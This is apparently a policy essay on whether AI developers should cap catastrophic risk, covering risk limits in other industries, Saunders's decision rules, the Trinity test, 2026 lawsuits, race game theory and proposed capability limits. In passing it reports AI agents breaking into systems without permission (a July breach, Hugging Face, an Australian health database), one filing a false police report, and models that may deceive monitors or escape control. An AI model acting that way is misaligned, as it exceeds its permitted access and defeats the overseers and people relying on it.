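A shorter proposal has attracted much wider support. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and controllably. More than 1,000 people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Trump ally Steve Bannon, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs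 of Staff (Nolan, 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*).

The condition of public support follows from the argument about consent. Even a safe superintelligence could take people's jobs and much of their say over their own future, so the signatories want the public to decide whether to have one. The institute also published a poll in which 64% of American adults agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable, while 5% supported the present lack of regulation. Its president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The poll does not support that, because the 95% includes everyone who was undecided. The poll also covered only Americans, who are about 4% of the people at risk.

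### Limits in other industries

Supporters of a cap can point to industries where regulators already work with numbers. Those numbers are in different units, so comparing them takes some care.

| Setting | Limit or goal | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Airliners, United States and Europe | About 1 in 1 billion per flight hour | One type of system failure that would cause a catastrophic crash |
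| Nuclear plants, United States | About 1 in 2 million per year | Prompt death in a reactor accident, for an average person living nearby |
| Nuclear reactors, United States | 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year | Severe damage to the reactor core |
| Industrial hazards, Britain | 1 in 10,000 per year | Death of a member of the public |
| Industrial hazards, Britain | 1 in 1,000 per year | Death of a worker |

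Aviation regulators derived their figure from past accident rates. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight hours, and failures in the aircraft's own systems had caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. The regulators assumed that a new airliner might have around 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the system-failure rate equally among them, which gave each a limit of one per billion flight hours.

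In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a safety goal based on the risks people already run. A nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbors' risk of dying in an accident. Americans then had about a 1 in 2,000 chance of accidental death each year, so the goal allowed a plant to add about 1 in 2 million. The commission uses the goal to guide its rules and does not fine plants for exceeding it.

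The British figures come from the Health and Safety Executive, which takes consent into account. It tolerates ten times as much risk for workers as for the public, because workers have chosen the job and receive pay for it. Even below these limits, a company must keep reducing the risk until further precautions would cost far more than they are worth.

Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade works out to about 1% a year. That is 100 times the British limit for the public and 20,000 times the American goal for a nuclear plant's neighbors. The comparison is rough, because the estimate is an opinion about the whole industry's future systems, whereas the other figures apply to one plant or one source of danger. But even if the estimate were 50 times too high, the risk would still exceed the British limit.

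The nuclear record also gives reason to be cautious about such numbers. The world's power reactors have run for a total of about 20,000 years, and the cores of five large ones have melted: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, two and a half times the American goal, although only Three Mile Island was under American rules.

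### Saunders's principles

Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's framework sets a numerical limit on risk. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders, who worked on OpenAI's alignment teams for three years, proposes eight rules for making decisions without one. He wrote them for people who might be biased, misinformed or deceived. Such people can't rely on picking whatever seems to have the best consequences, so Saunders looks for rules that would still limit the damage if their view of the world were wrong.

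The first rule is to seek the broadest and most legitimate authority that the circumstances allow. Decisions about a risk to the whole world should ideally involve people outside the United States, and the public as well as governments. At the very least, some of the people deciding must have no great wealth or power at stake. Saunders would also not leave the decision to people who have spent years building a system and making it safe, because they find it hard to think critically about how it could go wrong. Developers often object that consultation would leak secrets. Saunders wants them to name a specific threat before relying on this objection, and points out that they can consult people about hypothetical cases well in advance.

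The second rule forbids a developer from imposing significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. The developer must count the harm to outsiders, assess harms as rigorously as benefits, and submit the evidence to independent reviewers. The benefits must also exceed the harms by a wide margin in case the calculation is wrong. Saunders thinks benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms are too small a margin, and that ten times might be enough if the developer is confident that its estimates are off by less than a factor of ten.

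The release in the earlier example is worth $5 billion and might do $10 trillion of damage, so society gains from it at any risk below 0.05%. A tenfold margin lowers that limit to 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000. But if the release were worth $1 trillion, the same margin would allow a 1% chance of disaster. The tenfold rule is therefore a strict form of cost-benefit analysis, and a fixed limit requires a ceiling that stays the same however large the benefit. Saunders would prefer a safety case showing that the risk is acceptable regardless of how useful the system is, but fears that nobody will understand AI well enough to write one.

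Saunders also ranks the kinds of evidence a developer might offer, from best to worst:

1. A mathematical proof that the danger is impossible, which Saunders considers out of reach for AI because nobody can specify the risks mathematically.
2. A solid theory that allows precise estimates, as in nuclear physics.
3. A safety case that the scientific community broadly accepts, combined with testing.
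4. Extensive tests that try to bring out dangerous abilities and fail.
5. A demonstrated danger that the developers understand and have fixed in a way that prevents all similar problems.
6. A demonstrated danger that the developers have patched, so that the particular behavior stops.
7. An argument for safety in which independent reviewers have found serious holes.
8. An argument for safety that no independent reviewer has seen.
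9. "Vibes", or a feeling that the system is probably safe after limited use.

Saunders considers patching unacceptable where a catastrophe is possible, because developers who don't understand a problem can't know how many similar ones remain. In OpenAI's test based on the July incident, Astra never attacked the surrounding security systems, but outsiders can't tell from that result whether OpenAI fixed the cause or only trained away the symptom.

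Four more rules apply to races. By Saunders's definition, developers are racing when they do something that would otherwise be bad for the world because they think it's better for them to win than for someone else to, even if this doesn't make anyone else hurry. First, such developers should write down in advance when and how they would stop. A company could, for example, stop making models more capable and work on products and reliability instead. Second, they should check that the race is real, since a rival close behind may have got there by copying the leader and be unable to overtake. Third, they should weigh how bad the rival's victory would be against the danger of racing. Fourth, they should seriously try alternatives, such as negotiating or hiring away the rival's best scientists.

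The last two rules are to give no power to unaccountable people and to notice when you can no longer keep to your own principles. When that happens, the safest course is usually to leave, as Saunders did. While OpenAI was drafting its first Preparedness Framework, a senior executive asked whether the company might someday want to deploy a model at the Critical level. Saunders and several colleagues argued that OpenAI should commit not to release such a model unless it could reduce the risk. They give the company credit for adopting such a commitment, but the chief executive still had the main say in whether a model had become safe enough. The situation the executive had asked about later arose, when OpenAI judged Astra to be Critical and released it with safeguards.

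### Igniting the atmosphere

Saunders's model for a high-risk decision is Trinity, the first atomic test, on July 16, 1945. Some scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American program to build the bomb, had feared the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end all life on Earth. Saunders could accept the test given strong enough evidence that this wouldn't happen, but thinks a 1 in 1,000 chance would probably have been too high. That figure suits a single test better than a whole industry, where the risks add up. If five developers each made ten decisions a year at a risk of 1 in 1,000, the chance of disaster would be almost 5% a year.

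In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the danger that extreme heat could ignite the atmosphere. About four-fifths of the air is nitrogen, whose nuclei can fuse at extreme temperatures and release energy. If this fusion produced energy faster than the burning air lost it, the fire could spread around the world. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* recounts how Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin worked out the chances.

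The three physicists compared the rate at which reacting air would gain energy with the rate at which it would lose it. Hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, which give it off as radiation, and the radiation escapes because air is so transparent. Where the physicists did not know a quantity, they chose a value that made a chain reaction more likely. In one version, for example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei reacted every time they met. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest just above 100 billion degrees Celsius, where the losses were 1.6 times the gains. No bomb then under consideration could have heated enough air to that temperature, and in a larger fireball the radiation would have drawn still more energy from the electrons. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the written report, dated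 1946, concluded that a chain reaction in air was impossible.

It is less clear how sure the scientists were before the test. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, said he never believed in the danger and had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's first calculations. But a correction to *Principles for the AGI Race* notes that Enrico Fermi and others kept rechecking the result until the day of the test. The report ended by calling for more work because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental data.

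People often cite the episode as a precedent for a numerical cap. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck described an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. According to Buck, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Compton also refused to let a race justify the risk, because he thought it better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

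There are good reasons to doubt the number. The physicists calculated a ratio of energy losses to gains, which is not a probability. Bethe wrote in 1976 that there had never been a chance of three in a million, because ignition was "simply impossible". The Nautilus account questions how much of the interview took place, since many of Compton's quotes repeat a memoir published three years earlier almost word for word. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* also gives a different figure, one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

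The Manhattan Project physicists' calculation is a better precedent for a standard of evidence. The physicists identified how the disaster would happen, assumed the worst about whatever they didn't know, and still found a margin of safety. AI developers have no comparable equation for a model's behavior. The project is a much worse precedent for who should have the authority to accept such a risk. Congress knew almost nothing about the project, and the president was apparently never told of the danger, according to 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*.

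### The November 2026 lawsuit

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they asked the court to impose a limit that neither Congress nor the companies had set. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the order they want would stop the five companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best at the time of filing, and from letting AI systems run research toward more capable ones.

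Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from warnings by the defendants' own executives, including Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". The plaintiffs conclude that the companies are knowingly exposing the public to catastrophe. They also list harm that has already happened. One AI agent got into an Australian government healthcare database without permission, and another sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

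The nonprofits argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, and so breaking California's law against unfair business practices. Private plaintiffs can use that law only if they have lost money or property. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. That is a small injury to base an industry-wide order on. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported that lawyers were already skeptical in September that anyone could sue to prevent an AI disaster.

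Governments have brought suits that ask for less. Florida has asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and eight other states want to bar it from building self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over the July breach, which the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. This kind of case is more familiar because it concerns past carelessness that a court can examine.

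The nonprofits' order would limit capability, which is easier to observe than risk but is only a rough guide to it. The order would prohibit a new model that was slightly better at mathematics and much less likely to deceive its users, but would let the companies keep using their present models however dangerous they proved. A judge would also have to decide what "more capable" means when one model is better at programming and another at biology.

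A court has no financial stake in the outcome, which meets part of Saunders's first rule, but one judge in San Francisco has a weaker claim than an elected legislature to speak for the people at risk. Developers also face legal risk for slowing down. In September, AI users in Florida and California accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally restraining competition by publicly agreeing to slow down together, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

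### Objections to a cap

A cap on risk does little good if nobody can tell whether a developer has exceeded it. Even aviation regulators can't directly observe a failure rate of one in a billion hours, because a single aircraft would have to fly for 114,000 years to log that many hours. Engineers instead measure how often each part fails and multiply the probabilities. If two independent pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. AI developers have no such failure rates, and their defenses may not be independent, because a model that can deceive one monitor may be able to deceive another.

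Supporters can answer that the developer should have to show that the risk is below the cap before going ahead. This is a reasonable rule, but it would in effect ban the most capable systems until the science of estimating risk improves. It would also give a company that estimates its own risk a strong reason to arrive at a figure just under the limit, so someone else would have to make the estimate.

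Others object that someone else will build these systems anyway. In the earlier example, a careful developer added 0.5 percentage points of risk but reduced the risk from its rivals by one point. A cap of 0.1% on each company would have forbidden its work and left everyone in more danger. The people at risk might well have consented to that work if asked. This objection is serious for a cap that only one company observes, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty, but it is weaker for a cap that binds every developer. Companies also can't be trusted to decide for themselves whether they are careful enough to be exempt, because if five developers all go ahead, each believing it is the most careful, at least four are wrong.

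A limit can also be too strict. Traffic accidents killed about 39,000 Americans in 2024, or one in 8,600. That risk is above the British limit for industrial hazards, yet hardly anyone wants to ban cars. The British regulator also regards an industrial accident that kills 50 people as intolerable if its chance of happening is above 1 in 5,000 a year. If the limit fell in proportion to the number of deaths, an accident that killed eight billion people would have to be rarer than once in 800 billion years. No developer could show that its model met this limit, so a company couldn't use its model even to prevent deadly pandemics.

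Saunders's approach avoids this by counting lives saved, including those saved by reducing other catastrophic risks, as part of the benefit. Supporters of a firmer cap could instead set it well above the level that strict proportion implies, and let a legislature raise it for a particular system. A developer might then be allowed to impose a higher risk with a model that could end malaria than with one that writes advertisements, but it would have to make its case in public to legislators, who could refuse.

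## Whether one company's restraint makes the world safer

If only one company caps its risk, or delays or withholds a release, everyone can end up in more danger if a less careful rival takes its place. How much the company's restraint helps depends on how far ahead it was and what its rivals do next.

Some of the benefit of restraint doesn't depend on rivals cooperating. Each day the leading developer waits delays the frontier by a day, until its lead runs out. Suppose the leader would reach some dangerous ability on January 1 and its closest rival on April 1. If the leader waits six weeks, nobody has the ability until mid-February, so the world gains six weeks to prepare. If the leader waits five months, the rival gets there first, on April 1, and the world gains only three months. A developer in third place doesn't delay the frontier by waiting, but it does spare people the risk from its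 own models in the meantime.

This arithmetic holds only if the rivals keep to their plans. They might slow down too, because they have lost a model to imitate or their own staff start asking for the same caution. They might instead speed up, since a company three months behind would now have a chance to win.

### Two versions of the race

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the developers as being in a prisoner's dilemma. They might all be safer if everyone slowed down, but any company that slows down alone risks losing. Game theorists distinguish this from a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

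The table gives invented payoffs for A, one of two developers. These payoffs include A's profits, its influence and its own exposure to a disaster. The rival's payoffs follow the same pattern.

| What the developers do | A's payoff in a prisoner's dilemma | A's payoff in a stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain themselves | 4 | 4 |
| A races alone | 5 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| A restrains itself alone | 0 | 0 |

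In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing, whatever the rival does. If the rival holds back, A gets 5 by racing instead of 4, and if the rival races, A gets 2 by racing instead of 0. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 each, although they could have had 4 each by holding back.

In the stag hunt, the only change is that winning alone is worth 3. A now prefers to hold back if the rival does, but still races if it expects the rival to race. If A thinks the rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is therefore better when p is above two-thirds.

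Verification can therefore be enough in a stag hunt. If A becomes 90% confident, rather than 50%, that its rival will hold back because inspectors are checking, A switches from racing to holding back. Inspectors alone don't change A's choice in a prisoner's dilemma, because A would race even if it were certain that the rival had stopped. Racing has to become less attractive, and a penalty of 1.5 for racing turns the dilemma into a stag hunt in which A holds back if p is above 50%. A penalty above 2 makes restraint the better choice whatever the rival does. Penalties also need inspectors to detect racing. If they catch only one offender in five, a penalty of 4 averages 0.8 per offender, which is too little to change A's choice.

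Developers also compete more than once. Suppose that after each round there is a probability q of another, and that a developer whose rival has cheated will race from then on. In the prisoner's dilemma, cheating gains A one point now and loses it two points in every later round, so restraint is the better choice if q is above one-third. This is reassuring for ordinary product launches but less so for automated AI research, because a developer that expects the winner to gain a permanent lead doesn't expect another round.

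Which game companies face depends largely on how they value winning alone. A company that thinks a rushed system could escape its control gets less from racing than one that considers the danger small. Evidence of danger can therefore move companies from one game to the other. Axios reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the July breach the first he had experienced "viscerally" and said afterwards that the company might have to pace AI development so that society had time to adapt. However, executives in either game would say they wanted everyone to slow down, because both games score that outcome 4 and a race 2. The way to tell the games apart is to watch what a company does after a rival has visibly held back.

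### More teams and more knowledge

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model AI development as a race between n teams. Each team has a skill c, equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its system is safe if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory no better than a disaster.

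The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. It depends on what the teams know:

- If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, every team chooses s = μ/(ne).
- If each team knows only its own skill, it chooses s = c/(1 + e(n − 1)).
- If everybody knows everybody's skill and e is 1, the leader's s equals its lead in skill over the second team.

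(In each case s cannot exceed 1.) With μ at 2 and e at 1, these are the chances that the race ends in disaster:

| Number of teams | No team knows any skill | Each team knows its own skill | All teams know all skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, adding teams makes the race more dangerous because each has a smaller chance of winning and so has less to lose by taking risks. Knowing the teams' skills can also increase the danger. A team that knows nothing about them can't tell whether cutting a corner would change the result, so it may as well be careful. When all skills are known, a team that is slightly behind drops every precaution to catch up, and the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. If the lead is 0.1, the chance of disaster is 90%. But this knowledge can also make the race safer, since a leader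 that learns it is far ahead can be as careful as it likes.

Halving the enmity between teams, e, also reduces the risk, from 33% to 19% when there are two teams and each knows only its own skill. A developer that could tolerate a competitor winning has less reason to take chances, so public insults between chief executives may do more harm than they seem to.

The model leaves out a lot, so I would not read its percentages as forecasts. It assumes a single race with one winner and teams that can't negotiate. It also assumes that safety always slows teams down, but customers will pay for an AI model that does as they ask.

 

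The model helps distinguish two kinds of openness. Telling rivals how close they are to winning can make them reckless, but they may become calmer if a company proves it has kept a promise to hold back. The outside evaluators that Anthropic has let in could in principle provide that proof without revealing the company's progress, by seeing everything and reporting only whether it has kept its commitments.

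### Five chances to be wrong

Even developers that don't want to race can release something dangerous by mistake. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016. Suppose five developers could each release the same kind of dangerous model, and each has an independent 10% chance of misjudging it as safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one releases the model is 41%. With ten developers, that chance rises to 65%.

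If one of the five companies resolves never to release such a model, the chance that any of them does falls only from 41% to 34%. The outcome depends on the company that judges the risk most optimistically, so restraint by the most careful company helps least.

That company can do more by explaining its decision. Suppose half of all such models are dangerous, and each developer's tests are right 90% of the time. A developer whose tests find its model safe can be 90% confident that it is. If the developer then learns that an equally competent rival tested a similar model and found it dangerous, its confidence should drop to 50%. It would not get that warning if the rival shelved its model quietly.

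The developers could also decide together. If a release needed the approval of three of the five, the chance of releasing the dangerous model would fall to 0.9%. Giving every developer a veto would be safer still, but one developer's mistake could then block a safe and useful model. If each had a 10% chance of misjudging such a model as dangerous, at least one would veto it 41% of the time.

In practice, developers' judgments are not independent. They use similar tests and sometimes the same outside evaluators, so all five could make the same mistake. The chance that at least one releases the model is then closer to 10% than 41%, but agreement among the five is also much weaker evidence that they are right. The unilateralist's curse is strongest when a single release is enough to cause the harm, as with a model whose weights anyone can download.

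### How rivals responded to OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 were a rare chance to see how competitors respond when a leading developer stops. Anthropic did not match the August pause, having just said that its own safeguards made one unnecessary.

A month later its position had shifted. In an essay of September 12, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, citing OpenAI's July breach as one of two reasons. He wrote that every frontier company should act as if the breach had happened to it. According to Parekh (2026), in the investor's newsletter *AI*, Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed the essay within hours, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed.

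Agreeing in principle did not stop AI companies from racing. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight on September 29, during OpenAI's second pause. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's later statement that its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". That disadvantage would have been small if its rivals had also paused.

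Anthropic's own delay came in November. Amodei attributed it to the need for better alignment and security, though it looks like a response to OpenAI. But both companies had seen the same breach and the same acceleration in AI research, so they might have slowed down independently for the same reasons.

Anthropic waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, and Parekh notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The difference gives a clearer idea of how much competition limits a company's restraint, because Amodei is willing to wait four to six times as long if every company has to. A company in a stag hunt would behave this way, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma might also ask for a law that binds its rivals.

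The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks a 14-day wait is hopelessly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that self-improving AI might need six more generations of Claude to become extremely dangerous. Six 14-day waits would add 12 weeks, whereas six of the proposed legal waits would add about 12 to 18 months. Amodei calls the 14-day wait a small first step, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that it could get longer.

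Some critics doubt Anthropic's motive for proposing a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was ahead of its competitors when its chief executive made the proposal, and objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic's self-interest doesn't make the proposal wrong, but an agreement that freezes everyone's position would benefit the leader most, so the other companies have a reason to refuse and may demand something in return.

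Disclosure has spread more easily than delay. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in the September essay, and Amodei writes that, less than three weeks later, the White House accord advocated similar steps for the whole industry. A company that admits an evaluator gives up some secrecy but can keep training at full speed.

### The June call and the July letter

On June 4, less than four months after dropping its commitment to pause alone, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. According to Axios, the company disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code and warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. The two decisions are consistent, because a company that thinks stopping alone is useless ought to work for conditions in which everyone could stop. The Decoder's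 *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that OpenAI also wanted an international body that could slow AI development.

Employees of the leading companies took up the idea in a short open letter on July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. *Pacing the Frontier* warns that automated AI research could push capabilities beyond what people can understand or control, and that society may need "the option to buy time". It adds that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories therefore asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

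The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to akrolsmir's copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, gives a later figure of 1,324. The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

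An early count, which Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces, compares the signatures with staff numbers from LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

Senior people signed at a much higher rate than these percentages. Mowshowitz found SpaceX's AI division conspicuously missing, which matters because the least willing member limits how strong an agreement can be.

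The signatories did not ask any company to slow down at the time. They also did not say what should trigger a slowdown, who should order it or how to enforce it. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause but wanted to be able to have one later, with the support of a third party (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

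Mowshowitz defends the letter's vagueness because it allowed people who disagree about the size of the danger to sign. He adds that tools for slowing down take time to build, so waiting until everyone agrees would be too late. Soares, who wants a ban on superintelligence, welcomes the admission that society may need to buy time but thinks the letter is far too mild. In his view, its references to security measures and oversight make the problem seem manageable by ordinary means, when neither could contain a self-improving superintelligence.

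People gave up little by signing the letter, particularly at the two companies that endorsed it, so their signatures are weak evidence that anybody would accept a real delay. The letter may be most useful for showing each company how many senior people at its rivals worry about the same thing. In the stag hunt above, A would stop racing if the letter led it to put the chance of its rival's restraint at 70% instead of 60%. In a prisoner's dilemma, A would keep racing whatever its estimate.

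### A limit that rivals could measure

Developers can't agree on a limit unless they can measure how close each of them is to it. In November, Pachocki proposed using perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. If a model always gave the correct next word a probability of one half, its perplexity would be 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely words each time. A probability of one quarter would mean a perplexity of 4.

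Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a huge body of text, and that later training mainly harnesses it. OpenAI published its own scores for the first time. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, while the company's latest models score below 0.8, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. (Perplexity itself can't be lower than 1, but these figures are on a logarithmic scale.)

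Pachocki wants developers to promise not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they understand their models' behavior and have better tools for monitoring it. They would also agree on tests and on ways to check one another's safety claims. He does not say where the first limit should be or when it should apply.

A limit on perplexity has one clear advantage over a limit on computing power, because it would register improvements that developers make without using more chips. Developers keep finding such improvements, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a researcher at METR who thinks they account for much of the recent acceleration. The researcher was not sure that perplexity was exactly the right measure for pacing.

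There are good reasons for that doubt. Perplexity describes a model at the end of pretraining, before reinforcement learning teaches it to carry out long tasks. A developer could stay under the limit and still make its systems much more dangerous through later training, better tools or thousands of cooperating agents. Scores also depend on the test text. A company that had trained on that text would get a misleadingly low score, and one that wanted to appear under the limit could choose harder text. A neutral body would need to keep the test secret and run it on every company's models.

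Publishing the scores also tells rivals where OpenAI stands. Pachocki acknowledges this but considers the need for shared safety measures more urgent. In the race model, though, knowing where rivals stand makes a close contest more dangerous. The harm is probably small while customers can compare finished models anyway. It would be larger if companies published scores for models still in training, because a rival might discover that it was a few weeks behind.

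On November 30, eight days after Pachocki's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on the company's behalf. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its own future, and they think every frontier developer should be willing to promise the same.

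Constantin sets out two principles: the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, and a developer must show that it has adequate safeguards before it passes a threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman do not say where that threshold is, who would check that developers respect it, or what would happen to a developer that didn't. They leave it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

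Perplexity alone isn't enough to answer that last question. Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models predicted text better than people, although people were much better at most useful work. Setting a limit relative to human ability would require comparing models with people on real tasks, and models surpass people at different tasks at different times.

The lack of checks and penalties is more serious, because a shared wish needs them to become a stable agreement. The proposal needs at least an inspector if the companies are in a stag hunt, and penalties too if they are in a prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI's position is also not entirely consistent. Stanciuc reports that Altman has said no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do, yet OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable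 ones.

Amodei's proposals of the same day go further on enforcement. He wants government or licensed testers to be able to block both releases and training inside a company, and he wants capability thresholds that stop a model whose safety has not kept up. These would provide the inspector and the penalty, but only if legislators passed them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give its own accord legal force.

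### What would show that restraint spreads

The best evidence would be a case in which a rival gave up time or revenue after another developer held back, even though it could have gained by continuing. Endorsing an essay or copying a written policy doesn't meet this standard.

Researchers would also have to rule out other explanations. Two companies may slow down because the same incident frightened both, or because a regulator told them to. A company may describe a delay as caution when it was short of chips or its training run had failed. Embedded evaluators could help by recording each developer's planned training and release dates. If one developer then announced a pause, the evaluators could see whether the others' dates moved, and in which direction.

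The direction of the rival's response matters because restraint can backfire. In the example at the start of this section, the leader had a three-month lead and waited five months, which gained the world three months. If the rival responds by taking a month longer, the world gains four. If the rival finishes a month early, the world gains only two, and the rival may have saved that month by skipping tests. Judging the effect of the leader's restraint therefore requires looking at the rival's safeguards as well as its dates.

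By this standard, the evidence from 2026 is suggestive at best. Anthropic called a pause unnecessary in August and delayed its own model in November, as one would expect if restraint spreads. But the July breach, faster progress and Anthropic's own research could each explain the change. The response to Anthropic's delay will be a better test, because Amodei has said that no incident prompted the delay. Pretraining of Anthropic's next model is due to start in January at the earliest. If OpenAI or Google postpones a large training run before then, without a breach or a legal order to explain it, Anthropic's example will have had a measurable effect. Anthropic will find it harder to wait a second time if one of them uses the six weeks to take the lead.

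## Whether investors and corporate control leave room to stop

A developer that holds back a model still has to pay for its computers, most of which it rents under contracts that last for years. Its employees own shares, and investors have bought shares at prices based on the expectation of many more releases. Employees or investors may object to a proposal to stop, so it matters who has the authority to make that decision and who can reverse it.

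### What a month's delay puts at stake

Anthropic had $16.956 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and $895.4 billion in future purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026). That total excludes another estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments. At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic would need 13 years of revenue to cover the $895.4 billion alone. It signed these contracts because it expects its revenue to grow, and it can't afford them without that growth.

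At that rate, Anthropic's revenue is about $5.7 billion a month. Fortune (2026) reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* that OpenAI had about $50 billion of annualized revenue at the end of November, or about $4.2 billion a month. These figures are upper bounds on the sales each company would lose during a one-month delay of its next model, because it would keep selling its current ones. If the new model would have raised Anthropic's sales by 10% in its first month, the delay would cost about $570 million, or less if some customers bought a month later. Anthropic could also use the chips it had set aside for the new model to serve customers of its current ones.

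Losses after the month is over could be larger. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's growth in the third quarter at 45%. If that rate continued for a year and a one-month delay pushed all the growth back by a month, Anthropic would earn about $19 billion less over the year. This is an extreme case, since much of the growth comes from finding new customers for models already on sale. For a company with flat sales, as OpenAI reportedly had in October and November, the same calculation gives almost no loss.

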